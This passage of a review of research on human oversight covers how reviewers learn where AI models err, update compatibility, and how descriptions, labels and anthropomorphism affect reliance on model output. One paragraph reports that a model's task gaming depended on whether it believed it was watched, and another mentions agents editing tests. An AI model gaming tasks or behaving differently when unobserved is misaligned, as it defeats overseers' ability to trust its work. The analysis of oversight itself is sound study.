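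They expected two properties of a boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, to affect how easily people learn it. A boundary is parsimonious if it is simple to state. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is more parsimonious than the same rule with "and for younger patients with low blood pressure" added. Stochasticity is the extent to which errors fail to follow the rule. A boundary is not stochastic if the model errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, and is slightly stochastic if the model gets a tenth of those patients right. Errors can also look random because the person cannot see the feature that causes them.

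To test these ideas, the researchers built a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judges whether each one is defective. Players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for using the button. They received feedback after every round. The true answers were random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred.

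In one version, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost more on small blue ones before overriding Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a red one, the player realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of this player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

Each condition had 25 paid online workers. Players earned more when one combination of two features described Marvin's errors than when describing them took two such combinations, and they generally earned less as the objects gained more visible features. They could cope with some randomness. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of players choosing correctly rose over time. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, that share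 stayed close to half. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably also removed some slow learners, so the results may overstate how well people learn when a model errs.

The game involved coloured shapes and lay participants, and nobody varied what players believed Marvin was. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used a more realistic task. Participants played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which they could hand one of their two groups of soldiers to an AI. The researchers had planted flaws in the AI that made it fail in about a third of the attacks. One flaw made it stop shooting if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

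Participants then studied replays with explanations of what had driven each of the AI's actions. Their understanding of the AI and their scores both improved, whereas the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Besides avoiding the AI when it was likely to fail, some participants used their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the bottom left, so that the flaw never mattered. This is good evidence that people can use knowledge of where an AI fails once they have it. However, the explanations covered the causes of the AI's behaviour as well as the situations in which it failed, so the study does not show that a list of failures alone would have worked as well.

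### When a less accurate model gives better results

The payoffs in the Marvin game show how a simple boundary can make up for lower accuracy. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16, so accepting an answer makes money on average only when its probability of being right is above 0.8.

Suppose model A is right about 80 of every 100 objects, and the 20 it gets wrong are exactly the blue squares. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 verdicts and works out the blue squares with the button, earning 320 cents. Model B is right about 90 objects, but its 10 errors depend on a complicated combination of colour, size, shape and pattern that the player never learns. Each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, so the player does best by accepting them all, which gains 360 cents and loses 160, leaving 200.

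| Model | Right per 100 | Player's policy | Errors accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple boundary | 80 | Accepts all but the blue squares | 0 | 320 cents |
| B, tangled boundary | 90 | Accepts everything | 10 | 200 cents |
| B, if the player knew the boundary | 90 | Accepts all but the 10 errors | 0 | 360 cents |
| C, scattered errors | 98 | Accepts everything | 2 | 360 cents |

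Model C shows the limits of the argument. At these stakes, if a model is right more than 96% of the time, the player earns more with it than with model A, even without knowing where it fails. But if a wrong answer costs more than 36 cents, nine times the reward for a right one, the player does better with model A than with model C. Knowing where a model fails is therefore most valuable where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine or when an agent can delete data.

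The example assumes that the player can always get the right answer with the button. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, allow for human mistakes and effort. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. A person who solves the problem alone is right with probability a and spends effort worth λ. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)β, while solving the problem is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The person should therefore accept when

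p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a perfect human with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. If β rises to 9, it becomes 0.95.

The researchers then trained classifiers to maximise the expected earnings of a simulated human-AI team, even if this made the classifiers less accurate. In one test with hospital data on patient deaths, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, while expected earnings, calculated from the classifier's own probabilities, rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But when the researchers scored each decision as right or wrong, earnings fell from 0.80 to 0.765. Earnings scored this way fell on all four real datasets, for both types of classifier tested. So the most accurate model is not necessarily the best partner, but the researchers did not find a dependable way to train a better one.

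### How people extend a map

Players of the Marvin game kept seeing the same few kinds of object, but people can ask a language model almost anything. A reviewer therefore has to use the answers they have seen to guess how the model will do on new questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern of guessing the human generalisation function.

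They offer a hypothetical example in which one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model can answer every question the first can, and more. A user who tests the first may correctly conclude that it can only do arithmetic, ask it nothing else, and so get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If they then ask equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

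To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the participants how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. A statistical model fitted to the data predicted that people would revise their beliefs 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

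The researchers used the same statistical model to compare people's likely expectations with the actual performance of eight language models. For users who would rely on a model if they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from zero to one. For users who required 99% confidence because mistakes would have serious consequences, GPT-4 scored worst. People had seen a capable model succeed and become too confident about what else it could do. For example, when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, participants became more confident that it could solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong.

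These models are now several generations old, and the reversal was small. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best score at 0.392. The calculation also relied on predicted beliefs, and the participants had seen only one earlier answer, whereas a professional reviewer may have seen thousands.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether surprising errors discourage people from using a tool more than predictable ones do. Their 577 US participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent prize if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five.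 But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The bids also varied less than the error rates seem to justify. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted their instructions as much as the tool.

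Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance on a tool depends on how well its abilities match what users expected and how clearly users can see where those abilities end. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In this experiment, both error patterns were easy to see, which might explain why an unexpected one did little harm. However, the study measured willingness to use a tool, not whether anyone caught its mistakes.

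### Rare and irregular errors

It is hard to predict where current language models will make errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The researchers estimated that these five models would get a whole group right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, 85.8% of the time on average.

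A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four questions in a group right 80.5% of the time, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures had been independent. For each of the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so a reviewer who had seen a model answer a question correctly could not fully trust its next answer to the same question.

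In the terms of the Marvin game, this boundary is highly stochastic. A reviewer can still predict roughly where errors will occur, because 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about what was in an image. But a reviewer who checks every answer that depends on an image will mostly check correct ones. Across all 18 models, about 83% of answers to the original visual questions were correct, or roughly five for each wrong one. With the payoffs of the Marvin game, accepting those answers unchecked would even be slightly better than checking them.

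A reviewer's own sense of difficulty would be a worse guide to where a model fails. Models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was one of the models' weakest areas.

Rare errors also make it slower to learn where a model fails. Someone playing with a Marvin that is right 80% of the time sees about 15 errors in 75 rounds. With a model that is right 97% of the time, they would need about 500 outputs to see as many, and only if somebody told them each time whether the answer was right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they learn nothing from the errors they miss.

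Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates do not describe everyday use. The test also excluded tools and long tasks. An agent may have a more consistent weakness that a reviewer can learn, such as trouble with one company's file format.

### Updates that make a map out of date

Even accurate knowledge of where a model fails may soon be out of date. Of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting the questions in late July 2026, less than four months before they published their results. Some of the changes between versions were large. On the visual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered every question in a group correctly on all four attempts for 30.5% of groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 62.4%. A reviewer who had learned to distrust the older model's reading of images would raise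 many more false alarms when checking the newer one.

An update is more dangerous when it adds errors where the reviewer has stopped looking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. If the old system's five errors per 100 patients all involve younger patients, the doctor can catch them all by checking that group. The new system makes only two errors per 100, but if both involve elderly patients, the doctor misses them.

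Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if, wherever the user trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is right too. They also define a compatibility score for any pair of versions:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

In the doctor's case C is 93/95, or about 0.98. Such a high score shows that where new errors fall can matter more than how many there are.

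In a test of updates in the Marvin game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players earned more when the update only removed errors. When it introduced new kinds of error, they earned less than players whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn where Marvin failed.

Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved accuracy, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version had got right raised the scores and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only slightly.

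Some weaknesses do carry over from one model to another, even across companies. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed one question about spatial reasoning, with 78 failures in 108 attempts overall. The models failed its three variants only 11 times in total. A reviewer who happened to know about that question could keep using the knowledge after an update, but they could not have predicted the failure, because nothing obvious distinguishes the question from its variants.

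### Falling back on a general view

Defenders of the three views can reply that reviewers without usable knowledge of where a model fails still have to decide where to look for errors. On the day a new model comes out, reviewers have no experience of its errors, but they do have some idea of what kind of thing it is.

The text-predictor view would have helped reviewers catch some of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle that the researchers had altered. A reviewer who expects a model to continue text in the usual way would be wary of any question that closely resembles a famous one. But errors of perception were about nine times as common as these, and none of the three views would lead a reviewer to expect a model to miscount the keys on a ring.

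People's beliefs about what a model is also affect how they learn where it fails. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. In the StarCraft study, some participants understood a correct explanation of the AI's failures but rejected it because "a human would never fail in that way". Druce and colleagues also heard players say that the AI was scared of big enemies, when it may only have been attacking the nearest one.

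Supporters of the map can answer that such a case counts against the person view without supporting any other view. They can also argue that the text-predictor view helps with altered puzzles only because it implies where the model will make errors. On this account, a view of what a model is amounts to a very coarse map, though one that stays useful when the model is updated. It would be worth having only if it predicted errors better than a plain rule such as "check the images". There is little research to settle this. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI error, let alone compared knowledge of those patterns with beliefs about what the AI is.

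The reply is stronger for agents that respond to oversight. An error boundary describes where a model fails, assuming that the reviewer's checking does not change the answer. For example, DeepSeek v4 Pro's task gaming depended partly on whether it believed anyone was watching. An error boundary based on runs that the agent knew were monitored might not hold for other runs. To predict what the agent does in those runs, the reviewer would have to consider what it is trying to achieve, as the agent view recommends.

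## Experiments that change how the model is described

People with different views of language models usually differ in other ways too. A programmer who thinks of a model as a text predictor may catch more errors in its code than a novelist who thinks of it as a person, simply because the programmer knows more about code. To isolate the effect of a belief, researchers describe the same system differently to randomly assigned groups, then compare how the groups use it.

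Chen and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing whether a view of a language model changes what people accept from it.

### Machines, tools and companions

The three videos were each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and a similar account of how models learn from data. The machine video explained next-word prediction using the start of a sentence about a favourite summer activity. The tool video listed uses, such as summarising documents and drafting emails, and advised people to write specific requests. The companion video presented models as social beings and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

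The machine video presents the text-predictor view, and the companion video presents a warm version of the person view. No video presents the agent view. The companion video is based on Dennett's intentional stance, but its narrator talks about empathy and social intelligence and never suggests that a model might take shortcuts to finish a task.

The first study, in November 2024, measured the beliefs of 470 US adults who knew little about AI. They watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The gap was about half a point for cognitive capacities, such as knowing things, and for emotional ones. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on the ratings.

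Participants also rated how much they trusted language models' output. Trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31. The people who credited models with the most mind trusted their output least, which fits poorly with the idea that people trust a machine more once they see it as a person.

The second study, in August 2025, tested whether people accepted a model's answers. The researchers recruited 604 new participants and divided them among the same four groups. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. A fictitious model called Theta supplied an answer of about 100 words to each question. The researchers had prepared these answers with GPT-4o. They counted a participant as relying on Theta if the participant gave the same answer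 as Theta.

Half of Theta's answers were correct. Half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones contradicted themselves, so each person saw two answers of each of the four kinds. In one contradictory answer, Theta says that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies take divers to see it. Its main answer, that diving is possible, is correct.

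The videos did not significantly change how often participants agreed with Theta overall. They agreed 75.8% of the time without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. The tool video's viewers agreed least often, even though that video had produced the highest trust ratings in the first study. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

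The machine video made people's agreement fall further when Theta contradicted itself. Among those who watched it, agreement was 87% for consistent answers and 57% for contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all four groups. The difference from the group that saw no video was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

### A warning sign that did not track errors

This result fits the expectation that someone who sees a model as a text predictor will watch for self-contradiction. It also doesn't look like general suspicion. We can show this with signal detection theory by treating contradictions, rather than errors, as the signal and counting each disagreement with Theta as a detection.

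| | Disagreed with contradictory answers | Disagreed with consistent answers | Sensitivity to contradiction (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 38% | 15% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Machine video | 43% | 13% | 0.96 | 0.66 |

People who watched the machine video were somewhat better at telling contradictory answers from consistent ones, and about as ready to disagree overall. The calculation is rough because it uses averages from the researchers' statistical model and includes the machine group in the first row. The effect is also small. Each person saw four contradictory answers, so a difference of five percentage points means about one extra rejection for every five people.

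However, half of the contradictory answers were correct, so participants could not use contradictions to tell which answers were wrong. Across all groups, they chose the right answer about 45% of the time whether Theta was consistent or not. The experiment is still evidence that a description can change how people use a warning sign.

Whether a self-contradictory answer counts as an error depends on what the reviewer needs it for. Each of these answers contradicted itself, so each contained something false. An editor planning to publish the paragraph about Port Royal should have sent it back, but the participants' job was to decide whether the main answer was right.

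Participants also could not look the answer up, as most careful reviewers would. They noticed the contradictions, spending about 77 seconds on questions with contradictory answers and 57 on the others. They also wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question in 43% of contradictory cases, compared with 22% of consistent ones. Some of those who agreed with a contradictory answer might have checked it first if they could have.

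The published analysis does not show whether any video changed how people responded to wrong answers. The researchers included the correctness of Theta's answer in their main statistical model but did not let the effect of correctness vary by video, because they did not expect participants to know the answers. Their appendix breaks down participants' accuracy by whether Theta was correct and whether it was consistent, but not by video.

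Across all groups, participants were right 67% of the time when Theta was correct and 25% of the time when it was wrong. Since each question had only two possible answers, this amounts to a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 33%. Participants rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, giving a sensitivity of about −0.24. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's own hunches were misleading, which is plausible for questions with surprising answers. (In a separate analysis of agreement, the same gap fell just short of statistical significance.)

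As with the meiosis error that all twelve EduPanel experts accepted, changing how participants viewed the model could not give them the knowledge they lacked. The videos therefore had little chance of improving error detection, and the lack of an overall effect provides little evidence about reviewers who know their subject.

The machine video might still help where contradictions accompany errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and 10 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones contradict themselves. People who disagreed at the experiment's average rates would reject 5.3 of the 20 wrong answers and 12.8 of the 80 right ones. People who disagreed at the rates of the machine video's viewers would reject 5.6 wrong answers and 11.4 right ones, which is only slightly better on both counts. If none of the wrong answers contradicted themselves, as may often be the case with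 current models, the machine video's viewers would catch no more errors than anyone else.

The reason for the effect is also uncertain. The machine video probably did not work by persuading people that the model had less of a mind, because it did not lower their ratings of the model's mental capacities. Viewers may have inferred that a program adding one word at a time can produce text inconsistent with what it wrote earlier, although the narrator never mentions that models make mistakes.

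The result could also be due to the videos' endings, which give slightly different advice. The narrator of the machine video says people should know how models work so they can use them "more safely and effectively". The tool video ends by mentioning reliable information, and the companion video ends by mentioning when people can trust models. Some of the machine video's viewers may have been responding to the word "safely". Researchers could test this by repeating the study with identical endings.

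Chen and colleagues also examined whether people who credited language models with more mental capacities relied on Theta more. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for cognitive capacities was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. Ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement. The analysis was exploratory, and the causal influence could run in either direction, since about half of the participants rated the model's capacities after working with Theta.

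The correlation nevertheless helps explain why the companion video had so little effect on reliance. The video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If those ratings affect agreement as strongly as the correlation suggests, that increase would raise agreement from about 75.5% to 77%. With roughly 150 people in each group, the study could not reliably detect such a small change. Its results are compatible with either no effect or a small effect of seeing a mind in the model.

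Working with Theta seems to have weakened the videos' influence. Among people who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for those who had not yet used Theta and 5.41 for those who had. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. The researchers had excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. Professional reviewers see far more output than these participants did, so a five-minute description would probably affect them less. A belief a reviewer has held for years might be harder to change, but an experiment with a short video can't test that.

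### Competence, warmth and motives

Earlier experiments described a system's ability or character instead of explaining what it was. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked 260 people to plan a holiday with a chatbot. The chatbot was really a person who typed replies without knowing how the researchers had described it. Some participants read a metaphor that suggested high competence and little warmth, such as a shrewd executive, while others read one that suggested the reverse, such as a toddler.

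Two theories make opposite predictions about how an impressive description of a model affects people's evaluation of it. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expect, so the description should raise their evaluation. According to contrast theory, people notice the gap between expectation and experience, so the description should lower it.

Contrast theory better predicted the effects of competence. Participants found the chatbot more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor suggested low competence. When the metaphor suggested high competence, they judged the people typing the replies to be less competent than they had expected. Assimilation theory better predicted the effects of warmth, as people who expected a warm chatbot viewed it more positively and talked to it for longer. In a further study, people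 who had not yet used any of the systems preferred to try those that sounded both competent and warm.

Assimilation theory predicts that a reviewer who hears that a model is an expert will read a doubtful sentence charitably, while contrast theory predicts that the reviewer will be more struck by the mistake. The outcome probably depends on whether the reviewer can see the mistake. Holiday planners can tell when a reply doesn't help them, but few people can tell whether jellyfish went into space before cockroaches, another of Theta's questions. Khadpe and colleagues measured how people evaluated the chatbot, so their results cannot settle this.

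Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, came closer to the agent view by describing the system's motives. They told people that the same conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who came to see it as caring also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. A reviewer who believed that a coding agent was manipulative might read its reports more carefully or just reject more of them. Trust ratings cannot be used to tell these responses apart. A general motive such as manipulation also gives a reviewer less guidance than the narrower idea that an agent wants its tests to pass.

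If the person view raises trust, descriptions in human-like language should do so too. Inie and colleagues tested this with 954 participants and 16 invented products, paired by type, such as two health diagnosis services. One product in each pair had a human-like description and the other a plain one. The human-like descriptions used four kinds of language: words that present the product as a thinker ("knows", "decides"), words that present it as an agent ("monitors", "chooses"), biological terms ("neurons"), and verbs of communication ("tell"). Participants said which product they would trust more for their own use, or which would give its users better output.

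Overall, people were no more likely to choose products with human-like descriptions, though there were exceptions for particular combinations of product and wording. In the first of the two studies, when participants chose for their own use, they picked the recommender systems and personal assistants described as thinkers about 57% of the time. In the second study, Inie and colleagues paired each kind of wording with different products so that their conclusions would not depend on one set of pairings. They concluded that the combination of product and wording matters more than whether a description is human-like in general.

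This is evidence against a simple rule that human-like words create trust. It is weaker evidence about the person view, because a product pitch of under 80 words may not change what anyone thinks the product is. The participants also had no output to inspect. They might have preferred a plainly described diagnosis service and still have accepted a wrong diagnosis from one described in human-like words.

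### Labels that say AI wrote the code

Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues review before adding them to the shared program. Whenever a review tool shows that the author used AI, the software company is running a similar experiment without random assignment. If researchers show reviewers the same code with different labels, any difference in their responses must come from the label.

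In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured something close to error detection. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, which was labeled as written by either a person or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others were not, so developers could both miss errors and raise false alarms. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

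Reviewers missed more errors when the code was harder to follow, but who they thought had written the revision apparently made no difference. A small effect of the authorship label could still have gone undetected. The experiment also tested only single revisions, which leave less to investigate than the hundreds of lines an agent might submit.

Two smaller studies did find effects. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model. Students who knew the code's source did more of some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. A 2020 study by Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests. The students accepted fewer of the requests that the researchers attributed to a machine, although the association was small. The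 supposed machine author was an automated repair tool from before the era of language models. A lower acceptance rate alone also doesn't show whether the students rejected more bad code or more code in general.

Tang's and Singh's results may differ because the tasks differed. Repairing code requires finding the fault, and knowing the code's origin might suggest where to look, whereas someone who only has to accept or reject a revision can decide without finding the fault. But 28 students are too few to support any explanation with much confidence.

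Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a larger experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, each with a short message stating whether its author had used AI to help generate it. The researchers also varied the author's job title between the most junior grade of engineer and principal engineer, a much higher rank.

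The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Reviewers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it, but they did not leave fewer comments on it. If comments reflect the faults that reviewers found, the job title improved their opinion of the code without making them check it less carefully.

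Butler and colleagues counted comments rather than bugs found, so their results are weak evidence of how well participants caught errors. Three of the pieces of code contained a total of eight planted bugs, but a comment might identify a security flaw or suggest a better name for a variable. Some participants at first left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

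Reviewers may also have overlooked the AI label. It was one sentence in the message, and the researchers did not directly check who had read it. In optional feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases for code with the label and in 7 of 236 for code without it. Some reviewers clearly noticed the label, but these counts do not show how many.

Other researchers have found that such labels do lower ratings. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, published in 2025, in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, even for proofreading. They also cite a 2025 study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues found no penalty at Microsoft, possibly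 because 98% of participants there used AI to write code. Their results rule out a penalty as large as the one in the Chinese study.

The contrast between adopters and non-adopters shows why it is hard to draw conclusions about mental models from these experiments. Reviewers who see an "AI" label learn who wrote the code but not what an AI is, so they rely on their own beliefs. One might check for invented functions, another for edited tests, and a third might relax because the assistant has been reliable so far. The average result across the three could show no effect even if the label changed what each of them did. In the Microsoft study, a human author also remained responsible for the labeled code, so reviewers could still think of it as the work of a colleague who had used a tool.

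Many reviewers say they treat AI-written code differently. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% said they initially trusted those from AI less. If they still had doubts about a change, 19% said they would block it if a person had written it, compared with 44% if an AI had.

Blocking more changes because of remaining doubts mainly shifts the criterion, but respondents also described checks that could improve sensitivity. For AI-written code, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve it, compared with 29% for code written by people. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written code, which is sensible if an agent may have edited the tests.

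If reviewers did all this in practice, an AI label should have changed the decisions that Singh and colleagues recorded. Reviewers may apply their stricter standards only to larger changes, or they may overestimate how strict they are. Asking about human and AI authors side by side could also lead people to emphasise the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which reports survey answers about AI-written pull requests, acknowledges that some of its questions drew attention to situations such as low-effort AI contributions. It treats the answers as evidence of what reviewers think and say, not of how they review code.

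## Whether seeing a mind in the model raises trust

Critics of friendly chatbots often argue that a human-like manner leads people to see a mind in the model, that seeing a mind makes them trust the model more, and that trusting it more makes them check it less, so more errors get through. If this is right, a company could help its reviewers catch more errors by making its model sound more like a machine.

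Even if every premise were true, the overall effect could be small. In a simple chain of causes, the correlation between the first cause and the final effect is the product of the correlations at each link. If each link had a correlation of 0.3, the model's manner would correlate with missed errors at less than 0.03. The premises may also use "mind" in different senses, so the kind of mind that a friendly manner leads people to see may not be the kind that leads them to trust the model.

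### What a human-like manner changes

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked 2,400 people in six countries to chat with versions of the same language model. The most human-like version had a name and a human icon, wrote informally at a varying pace, and asked warm follow-up questions. The least human-like had a robot icon and gave quick, factual replies. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher than the least. But they did not rate it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

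Participants then played a game with real rewards, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The average amount was almost exactly the same for both versions, and the researchers could rule out all but a small difference. These averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them, but these results are only exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. Entrusting points to a chatbot after chatting about everyday topics such as food is also very different from accepting its answer to a factual question.

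An earlier part of the project, with 1,100 people in ten countries, suggests that people's answers about a chatbot's mind depend heavily on how researchers ask. On a rating scale, 75% described the chatbot as conscious. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% its speed. Many people will apparently agree that a chatbot is conscious without having thought about it, and such a belief may have little influence on what they do next.

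### Intelligence and experience

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured people's beliefs about a model's mind and their use of its advice. In the study, 410 US adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

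Before or after the quiz, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on its capacity for conscious experience and for 20 other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten concerned experience, meaning feelings such as fear, guilt or happiness. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness. For consciousness, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

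The choice attributed to ChatGPT differed from the participant's on 39% of questions, and participants switched to it in 58% of those cases. Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often, by roughly eight percentage points for each additional 25 points in a regression. Those who rated its capacity for experience higher switched slightly less often.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to switch their answers to follow it (a correlation of −0.10). A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link between consciousness ratings and switching, but did not settle whether the link was slightly negative or absent. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on this particular quiz did correlate with switching (0.58). A survey that asked only about general trust would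 have misleadingly suggested that seeing consciousness in a model makes people rely on it.

The study is correlational, since the researchers did not try to change what anyone believed. Someone who already finds ChatGPT useful may rate it as intelligent for that reason and take its advice out of habit. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, but something else about them could explain both. Beliefs about ChatGPT's intelligence or consciousness therefore may not have affected people's decisions.

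Colombatto and colleagues also measured advice-taking rather than error detection, but their averages allow a rough estimate of how well people told good advice from bad. Each question had two options, so when a participant and the adviser disagreed, exactly one was right. The adviser was right in about half of these cases. The final scores imply that participants accepted about 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice, which gives a catch rate of 43%, a false-alarm rate of 40%, and a sensitivity below 0.1. People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT switched more often, and they probably accepted more of both right and wrong advice. If so, their criterion differed, but the published results do not show whether their sensitivity did too.

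### Why "anthropomorphism" is too coarse

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Researchers often treat it as a single quantity, but the results above suggest that this hides important differences in which characteristics people attribute. Suppose one reviewer rates a model at 70 for intelligence and 10 for experience, while another gives it 40 for both. Their averages are the same, but the first reviewer would probably take more of its advice. An experiment that raises both ratings, as the companion video did, might have opposing effects on reliance and show no overall change.

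The person view combines intelligence and feelings because people usually have both. A reviewer can separate them and credit a model with excellent reasoning but no feelings, as most people would with a chess computer. On a general knowledge quiz, calling a model intelligent is also close to saying that it is likely to be right. The link between seeing a model as intelligent and taking its advice may therefore reflect an ordinary belief that the model is competent, which someone with the text-predictor view could also hold.

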